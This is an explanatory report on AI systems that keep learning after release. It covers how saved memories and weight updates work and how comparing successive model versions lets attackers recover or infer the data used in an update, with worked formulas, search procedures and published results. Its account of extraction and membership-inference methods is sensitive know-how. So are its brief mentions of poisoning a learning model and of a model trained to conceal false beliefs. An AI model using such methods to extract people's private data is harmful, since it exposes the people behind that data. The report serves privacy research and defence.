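# Information leakage and unsafe behaviour in AI systems that keep learning after deployment

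## How AI systems go on learning after release

Continual learning is any process in which a deployed AI system makes lasting changes to its behaviour based on new data or experience. Most large AI models do little of it. A company trains a model, tests it and releases a version that stays the same until another replaces it. But systems that change during use are becoming more common. They mainly do this by saving notes about past work and, in research, by continuing to train after release. Any such change can reveal something about the data that led to it, and can also affect how safely the system behaves.

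### From training to release

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, consists of a very large number of connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. In training, a procedure feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output and shifts each weight slightly to reduce that error. The network stores facts, writing style and the habit of refusing dangerous requests in the same weights, rather than in separate parts.

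A language model is first trained at length on a huge body of text. Shorter stages follow, including safety training, which makes the model refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions. The developer then tests the model, freezes its weights and releases it. Users' reactions do not change the released model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post of 27 October 2026, still describes deployed models as largely static, with knowledge that stops at a fixed date.

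A frozen model's answers shift within a conversation because earlier turns form part of its input. This change doesn't last beyond the conversation, so it falls outside the definition above. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, instead counts adaptation within a conversation as the lowest level of continual learning. It excludes new versions released by a provider because they lack continuous and autonomous adaptation. That makes sense for testing, which is the paper's purpose. For leakage, who started the update matters less, because a new version trained on customer records can expose them just as an automatic update can.

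Their notation is useful whichever definition one prefers. Let x be a query and z the system's internal state, meaning its weights, saved memories and anything else that carries over. The system draws its answer from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system, z stays at its starting value, so the same query has the same distribution of answers for every user, every day, and the results of a safety test run before release still apply a month later. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, makes a the commercial case for this consistency in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, saying that people trust a model partly because what worked yesterday works today.

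### Why most models stay frozen

There is also a technical obstacle, catastrophic forgetting: new training overwrites old knowledge. The cause is visible in the basic training step. Write θ for the weights, η for the step size and L_new for the error on the new data. Each step is then

θ ← θ − η ∇L_new(θ)

where ∇L_new is the list of slopes that shows how the error changes with each weight. The error on the old data appears nowhere in the formula. If a weight matters to an old skill and moving it helps with the new examples, it moves, and the old skill suffers. Transformer notes that researchers first saw the effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, that it persists in modern language models, and that some evidence points to worse forgetting in larger ones.

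IBM sorts the remedies for forgetting into three families. Replay mixes old examples, or generated imitations of them, into the new training data. Regularisation penalises large changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known version from DeepMind, slows changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The third family adds capacity for the new material and leaves the old weights mostly unchanged. Replaying real examples has a privacy drawback that the other methods avoid, because the developer has to keep the old data.

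Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the most popular way to add capacity while training few weights. Suppose one layer of a model holds a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA freezes that grid and trains two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product has the same shape as the original and is added to it. This means training only 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. LoRA works well for small adjustments, though Transformer reports that it cannot handle larger changes of skill.

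Even with better remedies for forgetting, it would still be unclear whether a model should learn from everyone who talks to it. If every piece of user feedback changed the weights, hostile users could teach the model to be racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users might still erode its original training.

### Five kinds of change

A released system can change in five main ways.

| Kind | What goes in | What changes | Who shares the result | How to undo it |
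|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | All the old data plus the new | Every weight, from a random start | Everyone who moves to the new snapshot | Restore the older snapshot, or retrain without the unwanted records |
| Continued training | New data, often with some old data | The existing weights, or a small add-on | Everyone, or the one customer who ordered it | Restore the older snapshot, or detach the add-on |
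| Reinforcement learning on live use | The system's outputs and users' reactions | The existing weights | Usually everyone | Restore the older snapshot and lose all learning since |
| Weight changes during use | Whatever the system reads while it works | Some weights, often in a separate block | One user or everyone, by design | Reset the block; hard once its content has moved elsewhere |
| Persistent memory | Conversations, task logs, files | Stored text only | One user, a team or a group of agents | Delete the entry and every summary that repeats it |

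Scheduled retraining is the simplest and most expensive method. The developer starts again from random weights and trains the model on the old and new data together, which avoids forgetting.

Continued training saves most of that expense. The developer trains the existing snapshot further on the update set, which is the data used for one update but not for training the previous version. Developers usually include some old data as well, because the model can otherwise forget what it learned earlier. An update can also be limited to certain users. For example, Google's commercial platform Vertex AI lets customers attach their own LoRA add-ons to its Gemini models.

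Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of worked examples. The model produces an output, something rates it, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. After release, the ratings come from users, through a thumbs-up or through what they do next. The company behind the code editor Cursor said in September 2025 that it trained its autocomplete model this way, using whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Autocomplete is a narrow product, and rating a response in an ordinary chat does not immediately change the model.

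For all three, and for anything else that changes a model's weights, the developer can restore an older snapshot only if they kept one, and doing so discards the good parts of the update along with the bad. Removing the influence of one record while keeping the rest is a separate task called unlearning. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for the web search industry, describes unlearning as an open research problem in its account of Google's sleep method.

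### Weight changes during use

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe memory features as widely used, but general-purpose systems that modify their own weights after deployment as still at the research stage. Much of the prominent research comes from one group at Google. Its Titans design, from December 2024, runs a small memory network beside the main model. When the input contains something surprising, the small network immediately adjusts its own weights, while the main model stays frozen.

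*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) generalised the idea by treating a model as a set of smaller training problems nested inside one another, each updating at its own rate. Fast parts take in the immediate context, slower parts hold more stable patterns, and the deepest layers barely change. The prototype, Hope, beat a standard language-model design on several language and reasoning tests, according to the company's own results. Goodhart thought this approach reduces interference with earlier learning but does not solve forgetting.

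A model with fast and slow parts needs some way to move information between them. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, June 2026; earlier version September 2025) describes a method for doing this, called sleep. During a "wake" phase, the model takes input and holds new information in its fast parts. It then stops taking input and goes through two stages.

In the first stage, consolidation, the method switches on new low-rank modules, similar to the LoRA add-ons above, and assigns them to slow-changing memory. The model as it was when awake then acts as teacher to the enlarged model, which learns to reproduce what the fast memory held. According to DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*, a Turkish report on the work, part of the training compares the enlarged model's text with the teacher's, both for meaning and by Levenshtein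 distance, the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. This favours matching the teacher's wording as well as its content, so it would be prudent to check for word-for-word recall before using the method on private data. After consolidation, the method resets the fast components to make room.

In the next stage, "dreaming", the model generates practice text by routing its computation through randomly chosen modules, so that material from different fields mixes. A filter keeps the samples that look most useful, and the model trains on them.

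In the reported tests, the model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material available, with almost no loss of performance on the first. Ordinary fine-tuning caused a much larger loss. On BABILong, which tests finding and connecting facts scattered through very long texts, the model stayed nearly perfect at ten million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It scored 48.9% and 46.2% in two tests of absorbing new facts from documents, ahead of ordinary fine-tuning and of SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training material. With fewer than half the answers right, the method is still some way from being a dependable substitute for a full training run.

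The experiments used open Qwen models of 1.7 and 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards, and did not test Google's Gemini models. Search Engine Journal points out that the new facts came from documents rather than users' chats, that Google did not report how much computing a sleep cycle needs, and that nobody outside the team had repeated the results. Google announced no plan to deploy the method. Search Engine Journal also reasonably infers that a false fact is easy to correct while it is in fast memory, but that correcting it after consolidation requires unlearning.

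### Persistent memory

Most products keep the model's weights frozen, which is easier than updating them, and save text from past use for the system to read later. When Claude, Anthropic's model, appears to remember a user, it is reading from a separate database, much as it would read an attached file. ChatGPT's memory also works across sessions, and agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) often keep folders of notes.

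Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes how Claude decides what to save and how it later corrects what it saved. Its definition of agent memory is close to the one this report needs. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, the definition covers knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions. It excludes changes to weights, learning within one conversation, and the summaries Claude writes to continue a conversation that has grown too long.

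Stored text can change performance a lot. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports, from the same post, that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 on a set of database questions with memory and 0.655 without. These are the vendor's figures for its own product, but a gap that large suggests that memory meaningfully changes the system that was tested.

Anthropic also uses the word "dreaming", but for a different process from Google's. Between sessions, the model rereads its logs and corrects and reorganises its notes, without any change to its weights. In one test, Claude was playing the video game *Pokémon Red* and had written down the wrong location for a building. A run in which dreaming checked the note against the log and fixed it reached the next town, while a run that kept the faulty note wandered back and forth. Errors in memory, like correct entries, last until something removes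 them. In another test, Claude built a reference wiki from about 350,000 company documents, and the share of 25 questions it answered to standard rose from 13% to 48% as dreaming grew from 2 sessions to 128. Because dreaming merges so many sessions, a detail from one of them may survive in the wiki after someone deletes the original note.

Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents* reports that dreaming was released to developers as a research preview, built on a memory feature in public beta. Dreaming can pick up patterns across several agents. Developers choose how often it runs and whether its changes take effect automatically or only after a person reviews them.

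### What an update can give away

Researchers measure leakage from training data with two basic attacks. Membership inference tries to determine whether a given record was in the data. It works because models tend to assign higher probability to text they trained on, so an attacker can compare that probability with the one from a model trained without the record. Confirming that a record was included may itself be harmful. If all the records came from one clinic, for instance, it reveals that the person was a patient there. Extraction recovers some or all of a record's content, for instance by prompting the model with the start of a letter until it produces the address that followed. In a system that keeps learning after release, the natural target of either attack is the data used to update it.

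A tester can measure the risk of leakage without exposing anyone's data by adding a canary, an artificial record, to the training data. The canary might be a sentence that ends in a random nine-digit code. There are a billion possible codes, so if the trained model assigns a higher probability to the planted code than to any other, this would happen by chance only once in a billion tries.

Attacks of this kind can show that a system leaks, but a failed attack proves little, since a better one may succeed. Differential privacy offers a proof instead. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, let D be a dataset, and let D′ be the same dataset with one record added or removed. M satisfies differential privacy at level ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

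Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Including one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so a result with a 1% chance without the record has at most a 2.7% chance with it. This also limits membership inference, since an attacker who starts at even odds that a record was in the data can reach at most 2.7 to 1, or 73% confidence. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, and the formula alone rules out very little. Many practical methods add a small term δ to the right-hand side of the formula, which allows a slight excess over the bound.

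The protection a stated epsilon gives depends on the unit of data it covers and the route the data takes. A guarantee for one record is weaker for a person who contributed fifty, so developers who want to protect people have to define D′ by adding or removing everything a person supplied. The inequality also covers only what passes through M. Notes in persistent memory reach the model as plain text when they are used, so private training of the weights does not hide them.

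## Comparing two versions of a model to recover the data in between

An attacker with one version of a model has to separate the traces of one record from everything else the model learned. Having two versions makes this much easier. They share most of their training, so subtracting the old model's predictions from the new model's leaves mainly the effect of the data used in the update.

*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic study of this attack on language models. The attacker in the study can query both snapshots and see the probability each gives to every possible next token, but has no access to the weights and does not know what the new data contained. A phone keyboard is a plausible target because its prediction model is stored on the user's device, so anyone who copies the old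 file before upgrading has both versions.

### How the attack works

The attacker gives both snapshots the same text and compares the probabilities they return. Write p_old and p_new for these probabilities. The differential score of a sequence of tokens t₁ … tₙ adds up how much each token's probability rose:

DS(t₁ … tₙ) = Σᵢ [ p_new(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − p_old(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ]

No term can exceed 1, so a five-token phrase scores at most 5. A relative version divides each rise by the old probability:

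relative DS(t₁ … tₙ) = Σᵢ [ p_new(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − p_old(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ] / p_old(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

A rise from 0.001 to 0.011 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 both add 0.01 to the plain score, but the first adds 10 to the relative score and the second adds only 0.02. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that the relative score is less sensitive to the noise that appears when two models start training from different random weights.

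Suppose, to invent a case, that a company retrains its email autocomplete on a month of staff messages, and several of them mention that its Harlow plant closes on Friday. The attacker measures the phrase "Harlow closes Friday":

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Rise | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 10 |
| closes | 0.020 | 0.420 | 0.400 | 20 |
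| Friday | 0.050 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 14 |
| Whole phrase | | | 1.110 | 44 |

The three probabilities for the stock phrase "See you Friday" went from 0.050, 0.60 and 0.10 to 0.058, 0.62 and 0.12. Multiplying the new figures gives a 0.43% chance that the new model opens a message this way, compared with 0.35% for "Harlow closes Friday". Someone with only the new model would therefore come across the stock phrase first. But its differential score is only 0.048, so comparing the two models ranks the plant closure far higher.

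In this example the attacker already had a phrase to test. Finding one from nothing is harder, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ different five-token sequences. Beam search avoids checking them all by building phrases one token at a time:

1. Start with an empty phrase.
2. Extend every phrase on the list by each token in the vocabulary, adding that token's rise in probability to the phrase's score.
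3. Keep the k phrases with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. Repeat until the phrases reach the chosen length.

With k = 2, the first round keeps "Harlow" (0.010) and "See" (0.008), assuming no other opening word rose more. In the second round "Harlow closes" reaches 0.410, and the third completes the phrase. The first round is the weak point, because if two common words had risen by more than 0.010, a search this narrow would have dropped "Harlow" and never found the full phrase. The researchers used much wider searches, keeping thousands of phrases in the early rounds. They also ran separate searches from different groups of opening words, because the best results otherwise tend to begin the same way.

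The differential rank of a phrase is the number of sequences of the same length that have a higher score, so the most exposed phrase has rank 0. Beam search can miss some of the higher-scoring sequences, so its estimate of the rank may make a phrase look more exposed than it is.

### Tests on small language models

The experiments used recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time, and a small transformer, the design used in current language models.

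| Training text | Tokens | Model | Copies of the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.9 million | Recurrent, two layers of 200 units | 10, 50 or 100 |
| Reddit comments | 20 million | Recurrent, one layer of 512 units; or a four-layer transformer | 5, 50 or 500 |
| Wikitext-103 | 103 million | Recurrent, two layers of 512 units | 20 or 100 |

The canaries were grammatical five-word phrases that did not appear in the original text, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices". For each test, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained one model without the canary and one with it. In most combinations, the canary scored higher than any other phrase the search found.

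A canary's score depended heavily on its choice of words. With five copies among the 20 million Reddit tokens (about one canary token per million), a canary made entirely of rare words scored 2.83 on the recurrent network and 3.22 on the transformer, while one that mixed rare and common words scored 0.23 and 0.39. With 50 copies, the mixed canary scored 3.04 and 3.25. A few new examples shift a rare word's probability a long way because the old training text had so few. This is a privacy risk, since surnames and drug names are often rare too.

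An earlier attack by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on a single, similar model gives some idea of how much the second snapshot helps. Given the other four words of a five-word canary, the attack failed to recover the middle one. The two-snapshot search recovered some canaries in full that were less frequent in the training data.

The team thinks the attack works because comparing snapshots amplifies differences too small to notice in either one alone. Overfitting, where a model learns its training examples at the expense of general patterns, does not seem to be the cause. The team ended each training run when the model stopped improving on held-out text, and the attack also worked on the Wikitext model, which was too small to memorise much of its training data.

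Canaries are artificial, so the researchers also used real conversations as a stand-in for private data. They trained a model on the Reddit comments, then retrained it from scratch on the same comments plus messages from an internet newsgroup about either hockey or Middle East politics. For the hockey messages, the search was given no hint and returned phrases such as "National Hockey League champions" and "Minnesota North Stars playoff", along with nonsense like "Intention you lecture me".

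Some high-scoring phrases never occur in the messages. For example, the search produced "Partition of northern Israel", but the closest text in the messages is "shelling of northern Israel". An attacker without the data could not tell such blends from real quotations. The unprompted search is therefore better evidence that updates leak the subject of the messages than that they leak exact sentences.

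To recover a sentence exactly, the attacker had to supply at least its first word. Given "Turkey", a search comparing the two models ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. That sentence occurs six times in the political messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search of the new model alone, given the same word, did not rank it in the top 10,000, and ranked it in the top 100 only when the attacker extended the prompt to "Turkey searched an". This was the easiest of the four tested sentences to recover. "Israel allows freedom of religion", which occurs three times, ranked first only after the attacker supplied four of its five words.

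The paper gives the size of the political messages as 25,000 tokens in its introduction and about 430,000 in its results. The larger figure is more plausible, because 25,000 tokens across 940 messages would average fewer than 27 tokens each. The larger figure also fits the paper's statement that the messages equalled about 2% of the Reddit data.

### Retraining compared with continued training

On the recurrent Reddit model, continued training leaked more about the mixed canary than full retraining did, though the difference was modest at the higher frequency. One might expect this because the latest changes to the weights in continued training come only from the update set. The column headings show how often the canary's tokens occurred in the training text, and the maximum score is 5.

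| How the new snapshot was made | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, no extra public data | 0.23 | 3.04 |
| Retraining, with extra public data | 0.22–0.23 | 3.03–3.04 |
| Continued training on the canary and extra public data | 0.34–0.52 | 3.25–3.56 |
| The same, then a further round on other public data | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The results for real phrases were less consistent. "Little resistance was offered" had a relative score of 215 when the researchers continued training on the political messages alone, compared with 22 after retraining. When they mixed in public text equal to a tenth of the original training data, the order reversed, with 2 for continued training and 25 for retraining. "Center for Policy Research", which appears 93 times because it was in a frequent poster's signature, scored higher under continued training at every mix they tried.

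The risk is therefore clearest for updates that consist only of private data, which is how companies often specialise a model. Diluting such an update with public text also makes it improve the model less. Adding public text at 5% of the original amount, already about twice the volume of the messages, cut the improvement in perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 74 points to 18.

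Continued training has another drawback. After continued training on the private messages, the new model produced phrases closer to those messages even when phrases were drawn from it alone, without comparing it to the old model. After a full retraining, phrases drawn this way looked much like the old model's.

### What reduced the leak

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested four defences. One of them, hiding the private data among extra public data in the same update, did not work reliably. When the model was retrained, the canary's score barely changed however much public text was added. The attack ranks phrases by how much their probability rose between the two versions, and unrelated public text does little to reduce that rise for a distinctive phrase.

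A separate round of training on public data afterwards worked much better, cutting the canary's score from about 3.3 to 0.26. But the attacker in that test saw only the original and final models. If a developer also released the snapshot in between, an attacker could make the comparison that the extra round was meant to prevent. A longer series of releases would give attackers more pairs to compare.

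The researchers also limited the attacker to the new model's k most likely tokens for each query, while keeping full access to the old model. As k fell, the extracted phrases looked less like the private messages and more like text that could have come from either dataset. This limit doesn't affect users, because the top predictions stay the same. For the same k, however, models from continued training still leaked more than retrained ones. The limit also works only if the developer controls the new model, either by running it as an online service or by locking it inside secure hardware on the device, because anyone with the weights can calculate every probability.

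Differentially private training, which limits how far any one example can move the weights and then adds random noise, stopped the attack but ruined the model. On Penn Treebank, a rare-word canary inserted 50 times scored 3.94 after ordinary training, 0.0021 after private training at ε = 111, and 0.00045 at ε = 5. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from about 23% to 13.3% and 11.9%, respectively. It predicted little besides the most common words, so it would leak almost nothing specific about any training data.

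The formal guarantee did not explain the protection either, because it covered only one sequence. For a group of 50 sequences, the bound grows to 50ε, which is 250 even in the stricter case and too large to rule anything out. Private training can have other drawbacks in newer models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that privately fine-tuned models made up facts on unseen topics more often than their base model did.

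### Images, locations and changed records

Other kinds of model also leak information about the data used to update them. *Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on classifiers, which sort an input into categories and return a probability for each. The experiments used handwritten digits, small colour photographs and hourly counts of Instagram check-ins at places in New York.

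This attack trains a second network to interpret changes in the model's outputs, because a classifier generates no phrases for an attacker to search. The attacker first trains a "shadow" model on similar data to imitate the target, then makes 10,000 updated copies of it, each with a known update set. Next, the attacker runs the same 100 inputs through the original shadow model and each updated copy, and records how the outputs differ. The second network learns to recover the update data from these differences. Finally, the attacker runs the same 100 inputs through both versions of the real target and gives the output differences to this network.

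When an update consisted of a single item, the attack identified the item's category correctly 96% of the time for photographs (against about 10% for random guessing), 97% for places (about 29%) and 68% for digits (about 10%). It could also produce an approximate copy of the item. For photographs, the copy's error was less than half that of a random photograph from the correct category.

Reconstructing an update of 100 items was harder. The attack beat a set of representative examples from the attacker's own data by 20% for photographs and 25% for places. The intermediate images it generated were often blurry, and one showed an indistinct aeroplane against a blue background. They resembled the originals but did not reproduce them, so "reconstruction" here is weaker than recovering a sentence word for word.

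The attack worked even when the shadow model imitated the target imperfectly. Training the shadow model on check-ins from Los Angeles instead of New York increased the reconstruction error by 14%, but the attack still outperformed the simple alternatives. Adding random noise to the target's outputs as a defence lowered the accuracy of category guesses on photographs by 17% but barely affected the reconstruction of larger updates. Salem and colleagues did not test updates of more than 100 items or updates that mixed old and new data.

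Sometimes an update corrects an existing record, for example when a customer divorces or moves to another state. In *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023) tried to infer the corrected value. Their attacker knows everything else in the record, including the outcome that the model predicts. The attacker fills the missing field with each possible value, queries both versions of the model, and chooses the value for which confidence in the known outcome rose most after the update.

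On loan records with 51 possible values for the borrower's state, this attack found a move from California to South Dakota 65% of the time and a move from California to New York 6% of the time. The same attack on the new model alone found neither. New York accounts for 8% of the records and South Dakota for 0.2%, so rarity increased exposure here, as it did with the canaries. When 100 borrowers moved from California to New York in the same update, the success rate for that move rose from 6% to 48%.

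On census records with five possible values for marital status, the two-model attack identified a change from married to divorced 32% of the time. The single-model attack did so 12% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The single-model attack did better on one change, from married to separated (51% to 43%), seemingly because it predicts rare values too often. It labelled 77% of all records as separated or widowed, when only 4% were.

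Finding out which records had changed was much harder. With 100 changed records among 1,000, the attacker's best 100 guesses included 20 correct ones, compared with 10 expected by chance. In a larger test, about a tenth of 27,403 married people became divorced. The two-model attack found 35% of them and the single-model attack found 11%, but the two-model attack also raised many more false alarms. These rates imply that, for each attack, only about 13% of the flagged records had really changed.

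The census tests also favoured the attacker because both models used the same random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. With different seeds, the attack was less successful, but still more successful than the single-model attack. Hui and colleagues used only small models of tabular data, so their percentages do not carry over to language models.

### Private fine-tunes of public models

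The attacks so far require someone to obtain an old version of the model, but when a model is built from an open one, that old version is already public. Suppose a company downloads an open language model and trains it further on its own email. Staff who can query the result can also download the original model, which gives them access to both snapshots. The update set is then the company's entire collection of training email. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues described this danger in 2020, when GPT-2 was a typical public base model.

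Developers now commonly publish a model's weights from both before and after further training. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, give Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples where both sets of weights are public but the training data is not. They add that a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, while a fine-tuning dataset may take up less than a gigabyte, so the model has ample room to memorise the dataset.

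The method subtracts the base weights from the tuned weights to find the overall direction in which training moved the model. It then searches public text for examples that would together push the base model the same way. In a test on a news classifier, a replacement trained on examples chosen this way from Wikipedia reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen examples and 88% for the real data. The attacker gets a good substitute for the private dataset but does not recover any of its records.

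Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, come closer to the original attack. Their method generates text from the difference between two models by choosing each token according to

log p(t) ∝ (1 + β) log p_new(t) − β log p_old(t)

With β = 1, each token's weight is p_new² / p_old. A token that has probability 0.5 in both models gets a weight of 0.5, while one that rose from 0.02 to 0.2 gets a weight of 2, so the method is four times as likely to choose the second token. To keep the text readable, the method excludes any token whose new probability is less than a tenth of the highest. It starts from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", outside the usual chat format, so the attacker does not have to guess the subject.

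The test used four open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Each was trained with LoRA separately on five sets of invented facts, about topics such as drug approval and Roman concrete. For each of the 20 combinations, another language model summarised 50 generated texts, and a grader compared the summary with the invented facts. The average grade was at least 4 out of 5 in 16 combinations. A grade of 4 required at least two specific details, such as a name or a number, to be exactly right.

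The base model was essential for the largest of the four models, which has 32 billion weights. Its average rose from 1.82 without the subtraction to 3.49 with it, and better settings raised it to 4.36.

The method also recovered a detail that nobody had intended to teach. The language model that wrote the training documents repeatedly included a fictional expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez, and her name appeared in the method's output on all five subjects. On drug approval, she was in 56% of the training documents and 48% of the generated texts. On cake baking, she was in 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the texts. The frequency of a detail in the output is therefore an unreliable guide to its frequency in the training data.

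The comparison also gives usable information about larger models. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary web text through both versions of a model and counted which tokens' scores rose most often. They tested this on a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs and then to conceal them. The highest-ranking tokens, among them "chocolate" and "Kotlin", pointed to at least a third of those beliefs. They revealed subjects but not passages of training text.

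These newer experiments confirm that subtracting the base model brings out specific content from current open models, at least when the training documents repeat it many times. They did not test whether the method recovers a sentence that occurs six times in real email. Brzozowski and colleagues recovered question templates and made-up names from existing reasoning datasets, using a model with 1 billion weights, but they leave a systematic study of naturally occurring text to future work.

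Their attack also needs the full set of probabilities from both models, so it does not apply to a service that returns only the top few, or none. A company can't control access to the public base model, but it can withhold the tuned model's probabilities if it runs that model on its own servers and does not release the weights.

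## Why a series of releases reveals more than the latest one

Someone who has kept every released version of a system that keeps learning can test whether a known record was in the data for a particular update. This is easier than testing whether the record was anywhere in the training data, because the data for a single update is much smaller. The test can also show when the record was added. If a clinic updates its model every month with new patients, the first update that includes someone shows roughly when they fell ill.

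### A running average

The simplest learner only keeps an average. Suppose a system receives ten numbers a week and publishes the average of everything received so far. Write A_t for the average after t weeks and B_t for the average of week t's batch alone. Then

A_t = [(t − 1) A_{t−1} + B_t] / t

and rearranging gives

B_t = t A_t − (t − 1) A_{t−1}

Suppose each release is the average of all batches so far, and each batch has ten records. If the fourth release is 50.0 and the fifth is 50.4, the fifth batch averaged exactly 5 × 50.4 − 4 × 50.0 = 52.0, a figure the system never published. One record makes up a tenth of that batch's average but only a hundredth of the average after ten batches.

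To see how much this helps an attacker, suppose the numbers normally vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 4. The attacker wants to know whether a person with a value of 70 joined in week five. Weeks six to ten average 50.0, so the tenth release is 50.2.

| | Fifth batch, from two releases | Tenth release alone |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the average | 10 | 100 |
| Expected shift if the person joined | 2.0 | 0.2 |
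| Typical random variation | 1.26 | 0.40 |
| Value the attacker sees | 52.0 | 50.2 |
| How much likelier that value is if the person joined | 3.7 times | 1.14 times |
| Attacker's confidence, starting from even odds | 79% | 53% |

The advantage of seeing several releases is larger when each record contains many numbers, as real records do. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) derives bounds for averages of normally distributed data. Its formulas can be applied to a million records of 10,000 measurements each, with the last 100 records added in one update. In that case, no attack that uses only the final average can be right more than about 61% of the time, while an attack that uses the averages before and after the update is right at least 87% of the time.

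### Why later releases do not weaken the attack

Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, worked out the best possible test for an attacker who sees every running average and knows which batch to examine. The test asks how much likelier the whole series of releases is if the record was in batch τ than if it was absent. That ratio is a product with one factor per release, and all but one of the factors equal 1:

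p(A₁, …, A_T | in batch τ) / p(A₁, …, A_T | absent) = p(A_τ | A_{τ−1}, in batch τ) / p(A_τ | A_{τ−1}, absent)

The record arrives in batch τ and cannot affect any earlier release. Once the attacker has seen the average that includes it, later batches add no evidence about it, because they follow the same distribution whether or not the record came earlier. Michel and colleagues call this the isolation property. The strength of the attacker's evidence therefore depends on the size of the batch and on how unusual the record is, but not on when the record arrived or how many releases followed.

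An attacker who has only the latest release finds a given record harder to detect each week. In the example above, the shift caused by the record is 1.58 times the random variation in its own batch, but only 0.5 times the random variation in the tenth release and 0.16 times that in the hundredth.

If the attacker doesn't know the date, they can score every batch and take the highest result, but each batch adds another chance of a false alarm. A test that wrongly flags 1% of single batches will wrongly flag 9.6% of ten-batch series, so the attacker must set a stricter threshold. Michel and colleagues simulated this with batches of ten records and a record five standard deviations from the mean, as in the example. The attack with a known date kept nearly constant power as releases accumulated. Without the date, the attack lost power but still beat an attack on the final release alone.

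Missing some releases also weakens the attack but doesn't prevent it. From the fourth and seventh releases, the attacker can calculate (7A₇ − 4A₄)/3, the average of the 30 records that arrived in between. The record's weight in that average is 1/30, compared with 1/70 in the seventh release.

### From averages to trained models

Most models publish no average, but an attacker can often measure how well a model predicts a record. The usual measure for a classifier is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Training on a record tends to lower its loss, so the attacker compares the two snapshots on either side of the update:

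loss difference = ℓ_old(z) − ℓ_new(z)

loss ratio = ℓ_old(z) / ℓ_new(z)

The two scores can rank records differently. A loss that falls from 2.0 to 1.2 gives a difference of 0.8 and a ratio of 1.7, while a loss that falls from 0.3 to 0.1 gives a smaller difference, 0.2, but a larger ratio, 3. Jagielski and colleagues, who introduced both scores for updated models, showed why neither is always better. If the loss is the squared distance between the model and the record, one training step of size η on that record multiplies its loss by (1 − 2η)², so the ratio identifies the record perfectly. If the loss is the plain distance, the same step lowers it by exactly η, so the difference identifies the record perfectly.

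Under mild assumptions, an attacker who learns only whether each model classified the record correctly provably gains nothing from having the old model. The advantage of having both models comes from the finer detail in their probabilities.

An attacker who has the weights can do better. A training step moves the weights by −η times the batch's average gradient (the list of slopes in the basic training formula), so it contains an average too. The white-box score of Michel and colleagues uses three quantities:

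- μ, the gradient of a typical record at the old snapshot, which the attacker estimates from similar data
- δ = ∇ℓ(θ_old; z) − μ, the difference between the target record's gradient and a typical one
- N = θ_new − θ_old + ημ, the part of the change in the weights that typical records do not explain

For a batch of n records, the main term of the score is

−[n / ((n − 1) η)] Nᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

Here Σ describes how gradients normally vary, and its inverse gives less weight to directions where they vary a lot. The score is high when the unexplained change points in the direction the target record would have moved the weights.

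Suppose a model has a single weight, η is 0.1, a typical record's gradient is 1 and the target's gradient is 6. A batch of ten typical records moves the weight by −0.10. If the target replaces one of them, the weight moves by −0.15. Dividing the difference of −0.05 by −η gives 0.5, which is a tenth of the target's excess gradient of 5. Likewise, the value of 70 raised its batch's average by a tenth of its excess over 50.

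### Attacks on repeatedly updated models

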